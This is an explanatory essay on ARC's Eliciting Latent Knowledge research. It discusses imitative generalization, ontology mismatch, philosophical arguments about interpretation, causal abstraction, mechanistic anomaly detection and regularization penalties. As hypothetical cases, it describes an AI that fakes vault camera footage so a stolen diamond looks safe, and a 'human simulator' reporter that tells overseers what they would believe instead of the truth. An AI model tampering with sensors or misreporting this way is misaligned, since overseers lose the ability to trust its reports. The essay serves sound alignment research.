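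The builder's third idea is to let people borrow the efficiency of gradient descent. In imitative generalization, a search looks for the change to the human model that would most improve people's predictions. Let z be a proposed change, such as a new theory of transistors. A system first learns how a person with AI assistants would forecast footage after accepting z. The search then looks for the z with the highest score, which in simplified form is

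score(z) = log P(z) + the sum over training videos of log P(second part of the video | first part, actions, z).

P(z) is how probable people find the change before they see the data, and the sum measures how well they predict once they accept it. A person then uses the winning z to operate the vault and label the results. Nobody has to discover z by steps that people understand, so the builder can hope to find the best model available with about as much compute as it takes to train the predictor. A reporter limited to what people could have learned through science would get some of these labels wrong.

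The builder wants z to add transistor physics and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. The breaker replies that the best model may drop those variables. The same could happen to the people in the Game of Life example, who predict block totals with a table of objects. A search might give them the three rules for cells and a probability for each starting grid. With enough computing power, they would predict the totals far better. But the new model contains no D. If someone asked whether a D was crossing from one block to the next, they could list the likely states of every cell and still not know, because nobody has told them which cells make up a D.

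In a worse case, the new model may still have a variable called "diamond", but one that stands for something different. People would then confidently give wrong labels and might never notice.

P(z) penalizes a model without the familiar concepts, since people would find it strange. But that penalty is fixed, while the gain in accuracy grows with the data, so with enough data the gain can exceed the penalty. If the strange model scores 1,000 points worse on plausibility and gains a hundredth of a point on each video, it overtakes the familiar one after 100,000 videos.

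ARC mentions the more hopeful possibility that people will need this kind of search only for narrow subjects such as transistors and can keep their own broad picture of the world. It sets this aside because somebody may find it profitable to train a model whose broad picture nobody understands. This reasoning is reasonable for worst-case analysis, but it also means that premise 3 is weak for narrow models and much stronger for a single model that predicts everything.

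### Back to the starting point

Having the strange model is still useful. Christiano and colleagues compare it to being given the code for a simulation of our universe by the aliens running it, along with a computer to run the code on and a program that turns the result into video. Working out the code from scratch might take civilisation tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could watch themselves walking around and look for the parts of the computation responsible. The true correspondence might be obvious once they found it, and the search might take only a few years.

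If people could recognise the right correspondence, they could use it to define a loss function and train a reporter. ARC does not expect anyone to have time for this during real training. It wants a description of how a team with enough time could in principle recognise the right correspondence for any model the breaker might give them. Nobody has such a description, so people are left with a model that predicts very well, a few situations they can label, and a question about a diamond. If they train a reporter on those labels in the obvious way, they may get one that reproduces their best understanding of the model, which is the same problem they had with the predictor.

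A weaker version of premise 4 still holds. Labelling with the new model requires a correspondence, but nothing so far shows that the correspondence would be hard to recognise in practice.

Another doubt is whether easy labels could ever contain enough information. *Implications of automated ontology identification* considers a method that finds the mapping from a finite set of human answers to objective questions. The designers deliberately kept human values out of this data, so if extending human concepts correctly to new cases depends on those values, it is puzzling where the method gets information about them. One commenter found this less puzzling, arguing that the information comes from assuming that there is a true boundary between "yes" and "no" cases, and from being able to generalise a little further each time without crossing it. ARC's narrow questions mostly avoid values, but even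 for those questions, the labels must be combined with some assumption about which reporter is right.

Christiano first came to ontology identification from a different concern, that gradient descent might produce a capable agent with its own goals. Imitative generalization offered a way to learn what such an agent knows without building it. But the agent might care about something that is simple in its own model, such as its observations. In that case, people who adopted its model still couldn't tell whether its plans were dangerous.

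### Other candidates for the core

The most serious rival is learned optimization, where the predictor learns or plans while making a prediction. Suppose it trains a small model of how the objects in each new scene interact. The small model has latent knowledge of its own, and no fixed dictionary will translate it because the model differs from scene to scene. The reporter therefore has to train an inner reporter for each scene. It could use whatever careful method solves ELK, or it could simply train the inner reporter to say what a human would say. ARC calls the second option the meta-human-simulator. The predictor might also use an internal model to plan a series of calculations on a scratchpad, and those calculations could produce further knowledge.

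Christiano and colleagues have some rough ideas for dealing with this. People could use imitative generalization to identify the inner learner and then apply ELK to it. Training could require evidence that an answer is good, of the kind a solution to ELK would supply. Or a good solution might carry over to the inner learner without extra work, though they don't think this is very likely for the methods they have considered.

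ARC put learned optimization second because researchers can't say what the inner training should look like until they know how to train the outer reporter. They can, however, study ontology identification without any inner learner. ARC still thought it plausible that learned optimization would turn out to contain most of the difficulty.

ARC's practical advice even suggests the opposite ranking. For someone who had to deploy a powerful model with little preparation, ARC suggested training many different reporters and distrusting any plan if even one reported tampering. It thought this could plausibly work for ontology identification when combined with penalties and careful data. But it expected that the same methods would almost certainly break down for large enough models with learned optimization.

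Yudkowsky points to labelling errors. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, he is tentatively hopeful about current machine learning but expects that the best possible way to predict a person's labels will always involve modelling the person. ARC replies that a training method that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would also tolerate some small number of errors, and nobody can say how small until such a method exists.

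The more data the reporter needs, the more accurate the labels have to be. At one error in 100,000 labels, a set of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of being flawless, while a set of a billion contains about 10,000 mistakes. To keep a billion labels clean, people would need an error rate of around one in a billion. ARC considers such error rates achievable. It suggests training AI critics to point out how a human might be wrong, and using statistical tools to find the few labels that most influence the reporter, so that people can recheck or discard them. But it also expects the reporter to need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where the direct translator is complicated. Those cases also have the worst ontology mismatches, so label errors and ontology mismatch are less separable than the ranking implies.

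The third rival is weight sharing. A predictor that forecasts footage of people must already contain a good model of human behaviour, and a reporter could reuse it to work out what a human would say. Christiano and colleagues consider this almost inevitable if the two are trained together, and Christiano had this example in mind in earlier work. They set it aside because blocking reuse would not solve the problem. A reporter that can't use the predictor's model of humans can build its own, which may still be simpler than translating. A method that prevents this would have to rely on something other than simplicity, and would probably deal with reuse as well. They also doubt that sharing could help the direct translator, because the human simulator would benefit from the shared parts at least as much.

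This is a convincing reason to study the version without sharing, since that version is simpler and applies to predictors of any kind. Sharing could still make real failures more frequent, because it gives the reporter most of a human simulator without having to learn it.

Premise 5 is therefore sound advice about what to work on first, but little supports it as a claim about where most of the difficulty lies.

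### How sure ARC was

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made only a limited claim about how central the mapping problem is. Its announcement describes the mapping as "the core difficulty we discuss", which leaves room for difficulties it does not discuss. Christiano and colleagues write that they are very uncertain whether ontology identification is 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK. If it is 5%, "core obstacle" is the wrong description. They say they need to understand ontology identification better before they can tell whether their ideas for learned optimizers will work, or whether there are even harder cases.

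They were also no longer sure whether the problem had a fundamental difficulty or only many technical problems with particular methods. At first, it had seemed to them that the difficulty lay in finding any loss function that favors the direct translator. After trying several penalties, they thought some of them could deal with the simplest version of the human simulator. If there was a fundamental difficulty, they thought nobody had yet produced a counterexample that captured it cleanly. Christiano gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. ARC has since dropped most of the approaches behind this optimism.

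### The case that the mismatch never arises

Even if the first four premises are all true, ontology identification could still be a worst case that never comes up. Perhaps a reporter trained on easy questions will turn out to be the direct translator. Machine learning works despite no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning algorithm does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. It works because the problems people care about have a great deal of structure. Many problems are similarly intractable in the worst case but easy in most of the instances people meet. Every alignment method has to get around such results somehow, but researchers rarely learn much by studying them directly.

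The comparison with no-free-lunch theorems is weaker than it looks, because people stopped worrying about those theorems after seeing learning algorithms generalise well in a huge number of cases. To be equally relaxed about ontology identification, they would need a similar record of reporters answering honestly when the labellers could not have known the answer. The argument from labels can't settle whether reporters would do this, so it has to be tested in experiments on trained models.

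A sceptic might also prefer to work on human error, but this would still require the mapping. One could say that the owner of the SmartVault wants the diamond to be safe and mistakenly rewards good footage. A perfect model of human error would then recover what the owner wants, but in human concepts, and the AI would still need to know which of its own variables those concepts correspond to. If the model of error also supplied that correspondence, it would contain the mapping, and using the mapping directly would be simpler.

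More cautious optimists accept that ELK will be a problem for superintelligent systems but expect weaker ones, trained with methods like debate, to help solve it in time. Christiano's recent estimate in *Returning to ARC* gives this view some support. It puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%. Developers could still apply workable methods badly, so the remaining 70–80% is not a forecast of safety. The 20–30% covers every kind of breakdown, including one that closely resembles the labeller's problem. Christiano expects methods for monitoring AI systems to fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when somebody points it out, and says nobody knows when that will happen.

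### What ARC is trying now

By 2026 ARC's main focus had moved from better labels and a dictionary between two models to mechanistic explanations, which derive a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Christiano traces the alignment problem to the fact that nobody can explain why a neural network works. ARC plans to find a mechanistic explanation of a network's behaviour during training. Such an explanation could show that the network tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Christiano also hopes to use explanations to define a loss in terms of the causes of what people observe. For the SmartVault, this would mean rewarding whatever normally causes a diamond to appear on camera, without first finding "diamond" among the predictor's variables.

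Matolcsi doubts that this removes the difficulty. People often explain events by someone's goals. For example, food is on a shop's shelves in the morning because the staff are competent and stocking shelves is their job. A complete explanation of what happens in the SmartVault will probably need some steps like that. But if the whole explanation is that a very competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, it is equally true whether the AI protects the diamond or fakes the footage, so it can't distinguish the two cases that ELK is about.

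Matolcsi worries most about facts that a network has simply picked up from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and no analysis of the network will turn up a deeper reason. An explanation of the network has to include some facts like this without explaining them. If it also includes "the model behaves nicely when asked" as an unexplained fact, it explains nothing that matters for safety.

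In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that the group now has a clearer answer. It aims to explain everything in a purely computational setting and to accept brute facts only about data from outside, preferring the simplest ones. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes up a tiny part of a network, but the claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that looks for simple facts should break that claim down further. ARC has not tested this yet, but plans to once it can explain networks in computational settings.

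That is still some way off. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is running a contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve its estimates for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so have no latent knowledge to elicit. Christiano gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

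## Why the correct mapping is hard to define

The Game of Life example includes a hand-written mapping from cells to objects such as gliders, so researchers know which reporter is right. Nobody has such a mapping for a trained predictor. To judge whether a reporter translates the predictor correctly, researchers need a definition of correct translation that doesn't assume they already have the mapping.

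### Through reality and back

Christiano and colleagues have a picture of what this definition would look like. The predictor forecasts well, so its variables must correspond somehow to the world. People also predict the world fairly well, so the same must be true of their concepts. Correct translation should join the two correspondences, going from the predictor's variables to reality and from reality to the human's variables. Let r take each state of the predictor's model to the situation it represents, and let h take each situation to the human description of it. The mapping is then

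f(state) = h(r(state)).

If a state represents a thief driving off with the diamond while a fake sits on the pedestal, r maps the state to that situation, and h maps the situation to "inside a robber's pack". The reporter can then answer that the diamond is gone.

The formula gives the right answer here only because the example stipulates which situation the state represents. For a real predictor, somebody would have to work out r. A program can't look up a situation in the world directly, so it needs a description, and every description uses some ontology. If the description uses the human ontology, r is already the whole mapping. If it uses a third ontology, such as the physics of the distant future, there are two mappings to find instead of one.

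Christiano and colleagues accept this. They put "reality" in quotation marks and say they cannot specify precisely what the functions should do, or even why anyone should expect them to exist. They think a better philosophical account might be one route to solving ELK, though it may be unnecessary. *repl s and elk*, a forum post about the same mapping, has the same problem. It uses the mapping, which it calls F, to carry a human's utility function over to the machine's states, but the properties F should have must still be worked out.

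The obvious ways to define "corresponds to" don't work. Correlation can't distinguish a variable for the diamond's presence from a variable for what people will believe about it, because on ordinary days both rise and fall with the diamond. Causation, which many philosophers hold determines what a thought is about, can't cover plans that the predictor evaluates but the vault never carries out, because a theft that never happens can't cause anything. Similarity of structure, which de Blanc tried to capture with bisimulation, doesn't distinguish a skilful fake from the real thing.

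The route through reality doesn't require the predictor to be right. If the predictor wrongly infers that the thief will fail, r should return the situation the predictor expects, and a correct reporter will report that the diamond is safe. The goal of ELK is to get the predictor's beliefs in human terms, and checking those beliefs against the world is a separate task.

### Four mappings for three labels

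Without an account of correspondence, the only constraint on the mapping is that it must agree with what people say, and this is very weak. For example, if a predictor has five possible internal states and people have labelled three of them with an answer to "Is the diamond still there?", a mapping can agree with all three labels and still give any answer for the other two.

| State | What the predictor expects | Label | Mapping A | Mapping B | Mapping C | Mapping D |
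|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | diamond stays, footage is genuine | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| s₂ | thief takes it, footage is genuine | no | no | no | no | no |
| s₃ | thief takes it and visibly tapes a photograph over the lens | no | no | no | no | no |
| s₄ | thief takes it, footage is an undetectable fake | none | no | yes | no | yes |
| s₅ | diamond stays, footage is an undetectable fake | none | yes | yes | no | no |

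All four mappings fit the labels perfectly. A is the direct translator and B is the human simulator. C answers a different question, whether the diamond stays and the footage is also genuine. D answers yes when either the diamond stays or the footage is an undetectable fake, but not both. Nobody would want D, but its rule is nearly as short as the others.

If k states are unlabelled, 2ᵏ mappings fit the labels, so twenty unlabelled states allow more than a million mappings. Mappings can fit false labels too. If people had mistakenly labelled s₂ "yes", four other mappings would have fitted just as well. When any function can serve as a mapping, some mapping fits any set of labels that doesn't give the same state conflicting answers.

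### Putnam's swaps and Quine's rabbit

Philosophers of language have found that requiring a mapping to fit a whole language, rather than a single yes-or-no question, does surprisingly little to identify the correct one. A whole language adds the constraint that its sentences must be consistent with each other. For example, if the diamond is on the pedestal and the pedestal is in the vault, the diamond must be in the vault.

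In logic, a "model" of a theory is an interpretation that makes every sentence of the theory true. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every consistent theory in first-order logic has one. From the late 1970s, Hilary Putnam used results of this kind to argue against the view that even an ideal theory, one that is consistent and passes every test people could give it, might be false. Such a theory has a model, and if the model has as many objects as the world, one can pair each object in the model with one in the world and interpret the theory's words as referring to the world's objects. The theory is then true, whatever its words were supposed to mean. Anyone who thinks an ideal theory might still be false has to explain what makes one interpretation the intended one.

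A simpler version of the argument uses swaps. Suppose the diamond is on the pedestal, and an egg is on the floor beside an empty carton. We can reinterpret "diamond" to mean the egg and "pedestal" to mean the carton, and vice versa. We can also reinterpret "is on" so that it holds between two things whenever the thing swapped with the first is on the thing swapped with the second, in the ordinary sense. "The diamond is on the pedestal" now describes an odd relation between the egg and the carton, but it is still true. Every other sentence also keeps its truth value if we reinterpret the remaining words in the same way. Checking for logical consistency can't reveal the swap, because the new interpretation preserves every inference.

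W. V. Quine reached a similar conclusion about translation in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears people say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". The linguist can make each reading fit everything the speakers say by adjusting how they translate words like "same". Quine concluded that there is no further fact about which translation is right.

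One commentary on ELK from a logician's standpoint argues that gradient descent searches for an interpretation of the predictor's internal state that makes the labellers' answers true. Such an interpretation is easy to find because all the feedback comes from the labellers, whereas in translation between two human languages, speakers of both can point out mistakes. In the extreme case, the reporter predicts what the labellers would say and then constructs an interpretation of the predictor that makes it true. The interpretation can differ from one question to the next. This reporter does translate the predictor's state, but it changes the translation to suit each answer, so it is no more useful than a human simulator.

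Putnam's swaps are harmless to ELK. They leave every truth value unchanged, so a reporter that used one consistently would answer every question correctly, including whether a thief has taken the diamond. ARC needs correct answers, so it doesn't matter if "diamond" technically refers to an egg. The dangerous mappings are those like B, which give the correct answers on the labelled cases but diverge from them elsewhere. The philosophical arguments do, however, rule out defining the correct mapping as whichever one makes people's statements true.

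Critics answered Putnam that words refer to whatever causes people to use them. Putnam replied that this is just more theory, and that its own words, such as "causes", can be reinterpreted too. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), David Lewis objected that an interpretation has to satisfy the causal constraint itself, not just make a sentence describing that constraint true. Lewis also proposed that correct interpretations favour natural divisions in the world over arbitrary ones. His objection applies well to ELK, because a training penalty acts on the reporter's computation however people describe the penalty. But researchers still have to find a constraint that picks out the direct translator.

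### A map that finds any algorithm in any network

One promising constraint is to require the mapping to predict how a network's behaviour changes when a researcher alters its internal state, as well as to give matching answers. If a variable exists only in the mapping, altering the internal state assigned to it would probably have no sensible effect.

Causal abstraction makes this idea precise. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if some map translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

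1. Run the network on an input and record the activations, the numbers that its units hold, at one layer.
2. Pass them through an invertible function φ, the alignment map, and assign a block of the resulting numbers to each variable of the algorithm.
3. Replace one block with the values it has on a different input.
4. Apply φ in reverse, put the result back in the network and let it finish.
5. Make the matching replacement in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

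The share of cases in which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. Sutter and colleagues proved that under five assumptions there is always a φ that makes the agreement perfect, for any algorithm that solves the task and any network. They assume that

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are;
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer;
- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
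- the network has enough layers and units to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If every input produces distinct activations in every layer, φ can identify the input from those activations. If every output is reachable from every layer, φ can choose activations that make the rest of the network produce whatever the algorithm requires. φ, rather than the network, then computes the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues show that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers, the architecture behind language models, when their weights are random and their activations are computed without rounding. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

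This theorem might have little practical importance if training could not find such maps, so the researchers tested whether it could. In one task, Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The correct answer is Juana. The algorithm has one hidden variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Changing this variable should change the answer to the other name. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters learned the task, but φ could align the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was also perfect at every size for untrained models with random weights.

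A random network has not learned anything about givers and recipients, so in that case φ must supply the algorithm. Fully trained small models were harder to align than random ones. In a second task, a small network receives two pairs of vectors and classifies whether the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. The most powerful maps scored over 80% on random networks in this task.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. One algorithm for the second task, which just copies the first vector into a variable, stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Further tests suggested that the maps were too small for it. The other learned maps did work on held-out examples, so they did more than memorise cases.

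When φ was a simple map that could only rotate or reflect the activations, it came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and its score roughly followed the model's own ability over the course of training. This suggests that a simple map that works gives us some information about the network. The dilemma in the title is that some information probably isn't stored in such a simple form, but once more complicated maps are allowed, nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated they can be.

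Christiano and colleagues expect ELK to be hardest when human concepts are very complicated functions of the predictor's internals, especially when identifying those concepts takes more complexity than the predictor has. A reporter that complex can make up the structure its evaluators are looking for. Restricting the reporter to simple maps would prevent this but would also exclude the direct translator. So intervening on the network is a useful test of a proposed mapping, but it can't define the correct one.

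### When a model knows the answer

ARC avoids having to define the correct mapping by asking only when a reporter has clearly given a worse answer than the model knew how to give. A fuller checklist expands on the breaker's three claims: that the model understands the question, that the answer is wrong, and that the model knows it is wrong. Let Z be the fact in question, A the reporter's answer and A′ a better one. Christiano and colleagues are confident that the model knew how to give a better answer if all of the following hold.

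- The question is plainly about Z, both here and in the relevant training examples.
- A and A′ are very different answers.
- Z has observable effects, which people roughly understand.
- The model can predict how people talk about Z, even in hypothetical cases, and would answer correctly wherever people can work out Z for themselves.
- Z matters to the training loss, because the best output would have been very different if Z had been different.
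- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks Z, and the model's loss is lower because it does.
- On this input, that feature makes the model's output score much better in the real world than it would in a counterfactual world where A was right.

Suppose the thief's tampering makes the picture flicker for a second, people think nothing of it, and the predictor forecasts the flicker. If the diamond were safe and nobody had touched the camera, there would be no flicker and the forecast would be less accurate, so the last condition holds. Now suppose the fake is flawless. The footage is the same whether or not the diamond is there, so the forecast is equally accurate in both cases and the last condition fails. Yet the predictor may still know that the diamond is gone. ARC allows for this, since it doesn't claim the conditions are necessary for knowledge. But for flawless fakes, the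 evidence of knowledge has to come from other inputs, where the same feature helped the predictor forecast the traces left by imperfect fakes.

Words like "tracks" and "counterfactual" are also about as hard to define as "corresponds". ARC says it doesn't expect a formal definition until somebody has solved the problem, and that human judgement is the final arbiter until then.

Borderline cases show how this judgement works. Miasma fails the checklist at the start, because a question about bad air isn't plainly about anything.

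The replaced chair is a harder case if somebody swaps its parts one at a time instead of all at once, because people can then disagree about whether it is still the same chair. ARC doesn't need the reporter to resolve this, as long as the reporter doesn't report that nothing has happened. ARC treats the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks over many years, the same way.

In another case, an AI has to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. Nobody has settled which arrangements of atoms count as strawberries, so ARC asks how the object came to be like a strawberry rather than whether it is one. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from another plant. This history leads back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual and was unambiguously a strawberry plant. The manufactured object has no such history. The reporter's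 answer might be that the atoms came together by chance, or that something beyond human understanding happened. Either answer is enough to tell people that the usual explanation is false.

These questions may not reveal manipulation that only affects things people already regard as random. Suppose that tiny machines control some of Bob's neurons. Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7. People have no explanation for this beyond chance, so the reporter may answer "chance" even if the machines picked the number. But if Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, people would explain this by saying that he learned it and remembers it. If the machines worked out the answer and made him say it, the reporter must not say that he learned it at school. ARC hopes to use other means to deal with the manipulation that this kind of reporter could miss.

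### Judging a mapping by why it is consistent

In all of these cases, the clear question is why things look normal. Christiano and colleagues tried to apply the same question to the mapping itself.

A good reporter's answers should meet people's expectations, such as that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. Both the direct translator and the human simulator give answers that meet this expectation, but for different reasons. The predictor must contain something that makes diamonds stay put, and the direct translator exposes it. The human simulator's answers are consistent mainly because it searches for a consistent story that fits the footage. This difference was probably the lead that most excited ARC in 2021, although ARC admitted that the idea was vague.

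A "reason" is roughly a way of verifying that the answers are consistent. The least informative reason is "just because", which means running the whole system on many inputs and checking that the answers are consistent. A better reason might be that one neuron represents the diamond after ten minutes, another represents it after eleven, and a strong connection joins them. ARC also considered defining a reason as a chain of small relationships that add up to a large one, or as a matching pattern of conditional independence (which variables stop being informative about each other once others are known).

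Training could then search for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and prefer simple reasons or ones that depend on the predictor rather than the reporter. ARC suggested that a more principled method might be to treat the reason as evidence. Let H be the hypothesis that the reporter correctly matches the parts of the two models that stand for the same part of reality. In terms of odds,

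odds of H given the reason = prior odds of H × P(reason | H) / P(reason | a random reporter).

If a random reporter had a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, a reason a thousand times more likely under H would raise the odds only to about one in a thousand. Even odds would require a reason a million times more likely under H. The hope is that the human simulator gets almost no credit for its consistent answers, because it contains machinery that searches for them. Once we know about that machinery, the consistency is no longer evidence that the simulator has matched anything.

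This explains well why the human simulator seems suspicious. But H contains the phrase "the same part of reality", which was hard to define in the first place. The method can avoid defining it only if someone can estimate how likely each reason is under H, and ARC had no procedure for doing so.

### From reasons to heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) next set out to develop a theory of explanation that could apply to a neural network. A mathematical proof would explain a network's behaviour, but proofs about large networks are infeasible. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper from ARC, covers an open problem that ARC described as central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is a rule for making estimates before one has a proof. If nobody has given a reason why two events should be connected, the rule multiplies their separate chances to estimate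 the chance of both. When somebody does give a reason, the estimate is revised. The open problem is to find a general procedure that revises estimates sensibly for any reason given.

The two sensors in ARC's glider example show how such an explanation could pick out a concept. The second sensor fires exactly 100 steps after the first a hundred times as often as the presumption of independence predicts. Chance accounts for only one in every hundred of these coincidences, and the other 99 need an explanation. An explanation of the predictor's forecasts would be that five cells in a certain arrangement set off the first sensor, move diagonally across the grid under the rules, and then set off the second. This would identify the glider, without anyone having to label one, as the part of the predictor's model that accounts for the extra coincidences.

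The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this to the vault. Normally, the diamond appears on camera because it has remained in place. When the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen in a new case, the method checks whether this normal reason explains the forecast. A fake produces the same picture for a different reason, so the method should flag it as an anomaly even if no human could see it. The method should also catch the glider case that fools the human simulator, where a different glider reaches the second sensor on time.

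All of this assumes that striking behaviour usually has a reason that somebody could find. ARC turned this assumption into a precise conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). Consider circuits that reversibly scramble strings of 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random circuit would give each one a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. That makes about 2ⁿ expected cases, so a circuit with none is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. The conjecture says that every circuit with this property has a fairly short certificate that a fast program can check, and that at least 99% of random circuits have no certificate the program would accept. If the conjecture is false, some surprising behaviour has no usable explanation, and a mapping based on reasons may have none to use.

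The glider explanation is convincing because people already know how gliders work. By 2026 ARC was still working on how to explain networks with random weights, so no one had yet used the method to find a human concept inside a trained predictor.

### Where information about values would come from

*Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that a method that could learn the mapping automatically from a limited set of labels would be suspiciously powerful. The method must guarantee that the reporter is both conservative and helpful. A conservative reporter never says "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may wrongly say "no". A helpful reporter correctly says "yes" in at least one case that people couldn't label. The method can assume that the predictor computes something from which a simple function could meet both conditions, because otherwise the predictor might be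 a giant lookup table with no useful concepts to find.

These modest guarantees can build on each other. Researchers could start with a set of easy cases that people can label, and find a reporter. Every "yes" it gives outside this set is correct, so they could add those cases to the labels. They could then train another predictor, find another reporter and repeat, trusting a "yes" from any reporter found so far. If they can always find a suitable predictor, the process continues until it answers every case correctly.

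The authors don't prove that the process would ever get there, but they found no contradiction in supposing that it might. Their concern is that extending a concept to a new case often depends on what people want from it. The organisers of a paragliding event, for example, distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could have extended their concept in several reasonable ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A method that extended every concept correctly would need information about such purposes, which the labels don't contain. Programming it to stop before the unclear cases doesn't obviously help, because recognising those cases may depend on the same purposes.

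Commenters objected that the set of cases changes partway through the argument. At first it contains only cases where the question has an objective answer, but it later includes cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. The assumption that one can always find a suitable predictor becomes much stronger as the set grows, and there was never much reason to believe it for the doubtful cases. Another reply was that the true boundary needn't cover every case. A reporter could answer "ambiguous", and the vault could choose plans under which the diamond is unambiguously safe. A third reply was that some extensions are safe under weak assumptions. For example, adding only answers that follow logically from the labels can't go past the true boundary. The process would then stop by itself before it covered every case.

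One of the authors answered with an example in which surgery turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog can't digest any food on Earth and will starve. If the owner has never heard of mirror-image molecules and asks only whether the dog is healthy, it isn't clear what the reporter should say. The reporter can't treat every geometric change as suspect, because a mirror-image diamond is still a good diamond, and moving or rotating the dog is harmless. The author thinks the reporter would have to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds to tell which changes matter.

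The example is a strong objection to a method that promises to extend every concept, but a much weaker objection to narrow elicitation. The owner already understands the question "Will the dog be alive in a month?", and it has a clear answer. ARC requires a correct answer to that question, but would accept either answer to whether the dog is healthy on the day of the operation. However, the owner must think to ask the right question.

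The argument also depends heavily on the demand for perfection. If each round had a 1% chance of allowing a wrong "yes", the chance of a hundred rounds without one would be about 37%. A very reliable but imperfect method wouldn't become an oracle, so it avoids the puzzle about values, but it also lacks the worst-case guarantee that ARC wants.

Even a flawless extension could mislead the person who asked. In 1763 nobody knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose an owner at that time keeps a piece of jadeite in a vault, and the predictor's forecast includes a process that will turn it into nephrite. "The jade is still there" is true in the owner's sense, but leaves out a change the owner might care about if they knew of it. If the reporter silently adopts a more refined meaning, the owner will misunderstand its answers. A better reporter might answer that the jade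 is still there and add that this leaves out a difference people don't yet have words for. To do that, it would have to detect where the predictor's concepts are finer than the owner's, which again requires a mapping between them.

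## Why penalties do not select the honest mapping

Human labels fit both reporters equally well, and nobody can define the correct mapping precisely enough to test for it. But the direct translator and the human simulator compute their answers in different ways. Training can take account of this through a regularizer, a penalty on some feature of the reporter's parameters or computation. It then minimises

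total loss(R) = answer loss(R) + λ × penalty(R),

where R is a reporter, the answer loss measures its mistakes on labelled questions, and λ is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. If the labels contain no errors, the two reporters have the same answer loss, and the one with the smaller penalty has the lower total, however small λ is.

If some labels are wrong, the human simulator has the lower answer loss, so the direct translator wins only if its advantage on the penalty is larger:

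λ × [penalty(simulator) − penalty(translator)] > answer loss(translator) − answer loss(simulator).

Christiano and colleagues tried five penalties. For each one, they could describe a predictor for which the human simulator, or a modified version of it, would probably have a lower total loss than the honest mapping.

### Simplicity

The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, including how their concepts relate. The direct translator needs only a rule for finding each concept in the predictor, so a penalty on complexity might favour it, such as weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. Researchers could increase the difference in complexity by training a reporter to answer a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator would then need rules for only a few concepts, while the simulator would still need the whole model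 of human reasoning. If people came to trust this narrow reporter, they could require a general one to agree with it.

The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while the translator's complexity can keep increasing. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the world as rigid bodies, the translation may be fairly short. If it uses molecules, atoms or fields, each further layer lengthens the translation, which may eventually become longer than the human model. ARC admits that this example is unrealistic and that physics doesn't have endless layers, but thinks other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect.

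The Game of Life example shows how the simulator could become shorter than the translator as objects get larger. The translator's dictionary grows in proportion to the number of cells in the objects. The simulator instead needs the table of how objects behave. A moving pattern with a thousand cells takes up far more of the dictionary than a glider, but "moves diagonally" can describe both. Christiano and colleagues therefore expect the simulator's length to grow more slowly than the number of cells.

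ARC gives no figures, so these are invented. Suppose there are five kinds of object with n cells each, the dictionary needs one bit per cell, and the simulator needs 3,000 + 50√n bits.

| Cells per object (n) | Translator, 5n bits (invented) | Human simulator, 3,000 + 50√n bits (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 3,112 |
| 100 | 500 | 3,500 |
| 900 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 8,000 |

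The translator is far shorter than the simulator when objects are the size of a glider. The two are equally long when objects have 900 cells, and for larger objects a complexity penalty selects the simulator. Running time could follow the same pattern. The translator must check every cell of an object to find it. ARC assumes that people's observations become coarser as objects get bigger, so the work of interpreting those observations grows more slowly.

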